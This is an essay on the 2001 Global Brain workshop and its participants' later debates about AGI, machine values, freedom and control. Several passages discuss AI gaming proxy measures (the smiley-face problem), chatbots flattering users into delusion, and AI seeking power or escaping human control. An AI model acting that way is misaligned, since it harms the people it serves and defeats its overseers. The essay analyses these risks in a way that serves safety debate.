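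At GB0 Goertzel presented his company's AI system, Webmind, as the "cortex" of the global brain. A companion system, Webworld, would spread Webmind's work over many people's computers. He hoped the two would make the global brain more coherent and lead to superhuman intelligence. In a later talk quoted in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), he recalled that he had also wanted decentralised control, to keep organisations with narrow goals away from early forms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can learn and reason across as many kinds of problem as a human can.

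In H+ Magazine, Goertzel described Webmind's role as that of a "global workspace". According to global workspace theory, the brain broadcasts a difficult problem to all its specialised parts so that they can work on it together. Heylighen doubted that the global brain needed this, because a human brain can broadcast only one problem at a time, while billions of people and computers can work on many at once. Goertzel replied that problems too hard for any human might create the same bottleneck, and Heylighen agreed that this deserved more study.

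Stephan Bugaj, who also worked at Webmind, expected "augmented humans" to come before intelligent machines. He thought better interfaces, faster networks and collaborative filtering would give people something like an extended memory. As people and machines worked more closely together, they would build a shared context that made AI easier to train. He expected machines to remain worse than people at some things for a long time, so the two would continue to cooperate.

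Bugaj got the order of events roughly right. Search engines and smartphones came first, and the text that people put online later became training material for AI. Goertzel was wrong about the hardware, because companies did build enormous computers for AI even though the chips age quickly. A machine can earn back its cost before it becomes obsolete, and chips in one building exchange data much faster than home computers connected over the internet.

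### The exchange of 2011

Ten years after the workshop, Goertzel and Heylighen discussed the singularity in their H+ Magazine interview. Heylighen expected a near-term transition to a much higher level of intelligence, in the form of a global brain. He didn't expect superintelligent, autonomous computers in the near term, or progress that accelerated towards infinite speed.

Heylighen thought that growth would follow an S-curve, nearly exponential at first, then steady, and finally levelling off. He suspected that the steady phase had already begun, because people had seemed overwhelmed by change since about 2000 and this was slowing innovation. He admitted that this was a subjective impression, and it is also very hard to test, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as exponential growth. He added that the technical and conceptual infrastructure for the global brain was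 basically in place. This now looks premature, since Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, himself describes the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, as the key innovation behind modern language models.

Goertzel expected someone to build a human-level AGI on a fairly small network of computers within a few decades. The AGI would use the internet as a resource and make the global brain far more intelligent. Some AGIs would then stay connected to people and advance at a pace people could absorb. The global brain would serve as an incubator for others, which would leave the human world behind and develop faster, in directions people couldn't understand.

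Heylighen replied that the knowledge on the internet mattered more than the AGI. He argued that real intelligence requires constant interaction with a complex environment, and that the best available connection to the world was humanity with its smartphones, plus automatic sensors. He suspected that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, for example, would be of little use without a huge database of facts collected by people. Goertzel answered that Watson only looked things up, whereas a true AGI would think about what it read and might come up with ideas radically different from anything on the web.

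They also discussed whether anyone could measure the intelligence of a global brain. Heylighen thought not, because a hedgehog can solve some problems that a magpie can't, and vice versa, so neither is simply more intelligent. Goertzel mentioned a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who take a weighted average of a system's performance over all possible problems. The ranking then depends on the weights, unless one system is better at everything. Heylighen still expected a finished global brain to be much more intelligent than any individual.

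### The two forecasts and AI in 2026

Heylighen was right about the importance of human knowledge. In his 2026 paper, he argues that the billions of documents used to train language models condense what humanity learned over millennia by observing and testing the world. He expects diminishing returns now that the models have taken in most of this knowledge. An AI that rewrites its own program may become more efficient, but it doesn't learn anything new about the world. More computing power can't make up for missing data either. For example, no system can predict exactly who will commit a crime and when, because nobody has data on each person's feelings and circumstances at every moment. He therefore still considers a global brain of cooperating people and machines more likely than an intelligence explosion.

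Goertzel was right that AI would do more than look things up. Heylighen notes in the same paper that AI has recently proved and disproved mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled before.

He calls these results impressive but regards mathematics as a closed world with well-structured problems. He cites early evidence from Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. His hedgehog and magpie describe this situation well, since the same kind of system can settle a mathematical conjecture and still fall behind people in open-ended research.

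OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). He has an obvious commercial interest in this view. Goertzel has been more cautious about language models. He told Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that they are narrow systems that look general because their training covers so much, and that transformers might make up 20% of a future AGI. He also said they can't go far beyond their training. That claim is harder to defend now that AI has settled mathematical conjectures.

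Neither forecast quite fits how AI is organised today. The leading models are separate systems that companies train on human text and run in their own data centres. As Heylighen points out, a model's connections don't change when someone talks to it, whereas every click would have adjusted the links in the web that he and Bollen planned. Where a system runs affects who controls it, although Heylighen thought in 2011 that it hardly mattered whether an AGI ran on a few computers or across the whole internet. A company that owns a model can decide what it learns and who may use it.

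Edmonds's prediction about parts of the internet fits language models surprisingly well. A language model is a distinct unit that its owner can copy exactly. Training adjusts all its connections to improve the whole model's performance, and companies keep the versions that users find helpful. Edmonds expected designers to produce mere computers, but he also recommended less detailed design and a more evolutionary approach. Machine learning is a step in that direction.

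The idea of spontaneous emergence has returned, this time about AI systems rather than web pages. The philosopher Susan Schneider argued in her 2024 lectures in Lisbon that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network. She also warned that AI services from different companies might organise themselves into "megasystems" that nobody designed or fully understands. Edmonds's objection applies here too. A megasystem could have large effects, but there is little reason to expect it to think as a single mind if nothing selects it as a whole. A team of AI agents that one company builds, tests and replaces as a unit would be a better candidate for that.

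## Values, freedom and control in a global brain

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, asked at GB0 what a global brain would value. He used "values" to mean whatever counts as reward or punishment when a system learns. Emotions play this role in animals. He began his answer with the wiring of mammal brains.

### Why machines would become the largest nodes

In *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, Hibbard pointed out that the average distance between two neurons is about 2.6 connections in all mammals, from mice to whales. Each neuron in a larger brain has more connections, which keeps the distance the same. He thought that learning depends on this short distance, because a reward has to reach the neurons while the stimulus is still present.

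People can't keep adding connections in the same way, because they can follow only one or two conversations at once and know only about 200 people well. Hibbard concluded that if a global brain is to grow without limit and keep the distances between its nodes short, its largest nodes must be machines.

He estimated distance with a simple formula. If everyone has k contacts, one step reaches k people, two steps reach about k², and d steps reach about kᵈ. The network is covered when kᵈ equals the number of people N, so d = ln N / ln k. The figures below are an illustration and, except for the last row, assume that contacts are scattered at random:

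| People | Contacts each | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 200 | 4.2 |
| 12 billion | 200 | 4.4 |
| 6 billion | nearly 6,000 | 2.6 |
| Any number | 1 (a server that knows everyone) | 2 |

Real friends tend to know each other, so the true distance between people is probably longer than 4.2. Hibbard cited the popular figure of six.

The second row shows a weakness in his argument, because doubling the world's population adds less than 0.2 to the distance. Growth therefore hardly matters at any realistic size. The argument also works only if 2.6 is a requirement for a global brain too, which is doubtful. Delay also depends on how long each step takes. Hibbard admitted that people, unlike neurons, can remember what they did and connect it with a late reward, but answered that human memory is finite and would fail in an arbitrarily large network. A network of eight billion people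 isn't arbitrarily large, however.

The last row described the future he expected. An intelligent server would talk to nearly all of humanity at once, and most people would use the same one, because its value would grow with the square of the number of users. It would be a great matchmaker and a nearly infallible investor. It might reduce xenophobia, since people who trusted the same machine would distrust each other less. Huge numbers of people now talk to the same few AI systems, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compete, and no single server has information about everyone.

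Hibbard also assumed that large nodes would have more influence than people over the global brain's values. Connections alone don't give a machine that influence. A telephone exchange puts all its customers two steps apart and has no influence on what they talk about. A node becomes powerful when it selects what to pass on, as a search engine does, or when it holds information about its users that they don't have about each other, though even then the power may belong to the node's owner.

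### The happiness goal

Hibbard saw this power as both a danger and an opportunity. Evolution made people favour themselves and their relatives, but engineers can choose a machine's values. He proposed machines that would value human happiness and have no interests of their own. He warned that corporations and governments would have motives to build selfish machines instead, and wanted the Global Brain Group to help educate the public about this.

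He had described the method in an article a few months earlier. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic source of reward.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, asked in a 2006 draft chapter whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, arguing that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one.

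Yudkowsky answered in his essay *Magical Categories* that any set of example photos fits many different concepts, and that a machine may learn one its designers didn't intend. He illustrated this with a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to find camouflaged tanks. The network passed its first tests, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because the tank photos were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

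His better argument was that perfect recognition wouldn't help. A weak machine could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. A very powerful one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard's reply doesn't address this, because this failure doesn't depend on a recognition error. In 2004 Hibbard had added a rule that people's expressions of agreement should help to define happiness, but a machine could manufacture those too.

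Hibbard eventually accepted the point. Hibbard's list of his own work, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, includes a 2012 note titled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", and Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that his proposal might lead AI to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. His revised design has two stages:

1. One system observes people and builds a model of the world, including a model of each person. It takes no other action. Separate programs, each in contact with only one person, hold the conversations it learns from.
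2. A second system acts in the world. Before it acts, it shows possible futures to the modelled people, who rate each one from 0 to 1. It aims for the highest average.

The ratings come from models of people as they are now, before the AI has had a chance to change them. Suppose an AI can either cure a patient or operate on her brain to make her permanently delighted. She would later rate her life at 0.8 after the cure and 1 after the operation, so an AI that goes by her later ratings will operate. But if she now rates the operation at 0 and the cure at 0.8, Hibbard's AI will choose the cure.

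This removes the incentive to tamper with people's judgement, but the design now depends on how well its models predict people's judgements of futures unlike anything they have experienced. Yudkowsky expected learned concepts to fail in such unfamiliar situations. The design also requires close surveillance of everyone, which Hibbard called "extremely intrusive". He considered letting people opt out, but those who did so completely would have no direct influence on the AI and only other people's compassion to protect them.

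### Would people stay free?

Goertzel and Heylighen discussed a subtler influence, through recommendations, in their 2011 interview in H+ Magazine. Heylighen said people would get as much freedom as they wanted. Those who wanted guidance could take the first recommendation, and those who wanted to choose could explore a long list, as with Google's results. The global brain would also record the information behind each recommendation, so people could inspect the reasons and reject them.

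Goertzel objected that nobody has time to examine everything that influences them. People's surroundings have always shaped them unconsciously, but he thought it would be different if the influence came from a coherent system with goals. People might be less free but feel just as free, because they are good at convincing themselves that they are free.

Heylighen replied that culture was already much less chaotic than it seemed. He said it determines which side of the road people drive on, how they greet each other and nearly everything they believe, and hardly anyone notices. He thought a global brain would at least make its suggestions explicit. He had questioned assumptions since he was 14 and had little fear of becoming its "unwitting slave". Goertzel pointed out that both of them had grown up before the internet mattered much. He suggested that a global brain might offer more freedom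 to the few who wanted it while making most people stop wanting it. He wasn't sure, because the internet had also helped eccentrics find each other, such as the speakers of Lojban, a language based on formal logic.

Goertzel's argument is stronger here. Heylighen showed that unconscious influence is old, but nobody uses the rule about driving on the right to sell anything. When a company tunes a recommendation system to keep people watching, the system serves the company's goal rather than the viewer's.

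Goertzel and Heylighen agreed about secrecy. Goertzel noted that Google wouldn't explain its rankings because doing so would reveal its formulas. Heylighen called commercial secrecy "a major obstacle" to a true global brain, because outsiders can't easily detect whether a company has taken money to rank something higher, and can't improve its methods. He held up Wikipedia as a model of openness. Goertzel thought Wikipedia had many problems, and suggested "sousveillance", the writer David Brin's idea that ordinary people should be able to watch the governments and companies that watch them. Heylighen liked the direction but hadn't thought it through.

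Openness may not be enough, however. Heylighen hoped that the system could state its reasons, and language models readily do so when asked. But he noted in 2026 that they probably make up a plausible explanation, as people often do, rather than reconstruct how they reached an answer. He also warned that chatbots tend to please their users, and that some have encouraged people in delusions or suicidal thoughts. So a system can harm people by giving them whatever they want, even if it doesn't restrict their choices.

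In an earlier exchange on the group's mailing list, in June 2000, Goertzel worried that evolution had fitted people to nature and not to computers. According to Goertzel, Heylighen answered that the internet would adapt to people faster than they adapted to it, just as icons had replaced long lists of file names. That was a good prediction, but a network that suits people well is also hard to give up. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett warned about dependence on the network that same year. Dependence limits Heylighen's promise of as much freedom as anyone wants, because one person can ignore a recommendation much more easily than a society can switch off the network that handles its payments.

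### The fear of a totalitarian superorganism

Critics of the superorganism idea often suspected that it was a disguised argument for dictatorship. Heylighen replied in March 2000, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The superorganism*, with three main arguments:

- **Mutual dependence.** As organisations come to rely on each other, it gets harder for any one of them to dominate the rest. Integration would mostly restrict dictators and robber barons.
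- **Feedback.** A living system constantly corrects itself. The Soviet economy ran on commands from the top and paid little attention to their effects, which contributed to its collapse.
- **Variety.** According to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a system needs a wide range of responses to cope with a wide range of disturbances. A superorganism should therefore encourage its members to think for themselves. Even an ant colony finds more food if some ants leave the trail.

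These are good arguments against the Borg, the *Star Trek* species whose members all think alike, but they are less convincing against an ordinary dictatorship. A ruler may prefer obedience to efficiency, and Heylighen himself described totalitarian regimes as a product of the desire to keep power and privileges. Feedback can also help a ruler, because a government that can read everyone's messages has much better information than Soviet planners had and can use it to find opponents early. Dependence is often one-sided too, as it would be between Hibbard's universal server and any single user.

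### Whose values?

Hibbard's average of everyone's ratings assumes that people's values can be combined. Two other GB0 contributions show why this might be difficult.

Vladimir Mokiy, of the Informological Institute in Moscow, warned in his abstract on the Global Brain Institute's page that there was no "Global Ethics for the Global Brain". He thought humanity had no common worldview that could set clear principles for relations within the system, and that without one the global brain might hinder the development of individuals and society. He also expected it to produce illusions when it took on tasks beyond its ability. He based all this on "informology", a theory about the "potency" of planetary space, which his abstract gives no way to measure. His point about ethics doesn't depend on the theory, but he didn't say what the shared principles should be or how people who disagreed could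 arrive at them.

Anthony Judge and his colleagues had data on the disagreement, including a list of about 3,000 values with nearly 120,000 links, or some 37 per value. They compared world problems to neuroses and treated human values as what attracts or repels a global brain. They counted an entry as a problem only if its name was negative, such as "illiteracy" rather than "literacy". Each entry reflected the strong biases of the groups that had reported it, and the team wanted to preserve these differences while helping coalitions find enough common ground to act.

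The metaphor of neurosis is only partly helpful, because a neurosis is a disturbance in the mind, while illiteracy would exist even if every organisation thought clearly about it. The metaphor fits better when organisations know about a problem and keep responding in ways that make it worse.

The workshop's list of discussion questions shows that the participants were aware of the dangers. Those about values and control included:

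- Will the global brain have goals and values of its own?
- Will people be able to understand its thinking?
- Is it necessarily good, or could it be totalitarian?
- Could someone abuse its technology for selfish purposes?
- How can people protect their privacy?
- Could it escape human control, or even replace humanity?
- Who should control its development: universities, governments, the United Nations, companies or the grass roots?
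- Does it need a universal system of ethics?

The surviving records contain no agreed answers.

### Later work on AI safety

Hibbard kept working on these questions. In his 2014 book, the universal server from his GB0 paper belongs to an imaginary company called Omniscience, which supplies everyone with an electronic companion. The server learns a model of how billions of people influence each other, which is too detailed for any human to understand. The company's chief executive therefore can't give the server sensible instructions about the model, so he tells it to maximise profits.

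By then Hibbard thought the greatest risks of AI were political. His own formula shows why, since an AI that used it and worked perfectly could serve either everyone or a single owner. The AI multiplies each person's rating by a weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1, so in a fair system each of n people has a weight of 1/n. A company could instead set the weights in proportion to shares, so that someone with 30% of the shares would have a weight of 0.3 and most of humanity would have none. He also saw a danger in giving everyone a private AI, because the AIs would compete and safety rules would be hard to enforce.

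Hibbard had debated these priorities in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, which studied AI safety. In *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, they agreed that nobody could write down human values accurately. Hibbard expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to learn them, and was more afraid of one that knew its wealthy owners' values very well and dominated everyone else for the owners' benefit. Muehlhauser answered that a machine able to learn human values wouldn't necessarily care about them. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a technical solution and that their disagreement was a matter of intuition.

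Hibbard then campaigned for openness about what AI systems are for and how they work. He lists a 2016 petition for transparent AI, a panel that year on the ethics of the "emerging global brain", and a 2023 article on transparency that *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* rejected. The campaign continues his GB0 call for public education and the worry about secrecy that Goertzel and Heylighen shared.

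Heylighen took up the smiley-face dispute in his 2026 paper and sided partly with each man. He agreed with Hibbard that filling the universe with smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence, but he accepted that AI systems exploit badly chosen measures of success, much as teachers judged by test scores teach to the test. His solution differs from Hibbard's. He argued that no single formula can capture human values, because they come from many partly independent mechanisms, such as pain, taste, fear and social norms, which keep each other in check. Language models pick up some of this variety from human writing.

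He also rejects the fear that AI will try to take over. He argues that living things want to survive and compete because natural selection eliminated those that didn't, whereas AI has no such history and gets its goals from its users. The usual reply is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain resources and avoid interference. Heylighen answers that a language model chooses steps that seem plausible based on human writing, so a request for more paperclips won't produce a plan to make them from people. He adds that a machine that did try to maximise paperclips would have too many possibilities to calculate.

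The last point proves less than he suggests. No chess program can examine every possible game, yet programs easily beat the best human players, so a machine doesn't need a perfect plan to be dangerous. Human writing is also full of people who lie and seize power to get what they want. Heylighen's argument is stronger for a chatbot that continues a text than for an AI agent also trained by rewarding results, because this training can favour steps that work over steps its users would approve of.
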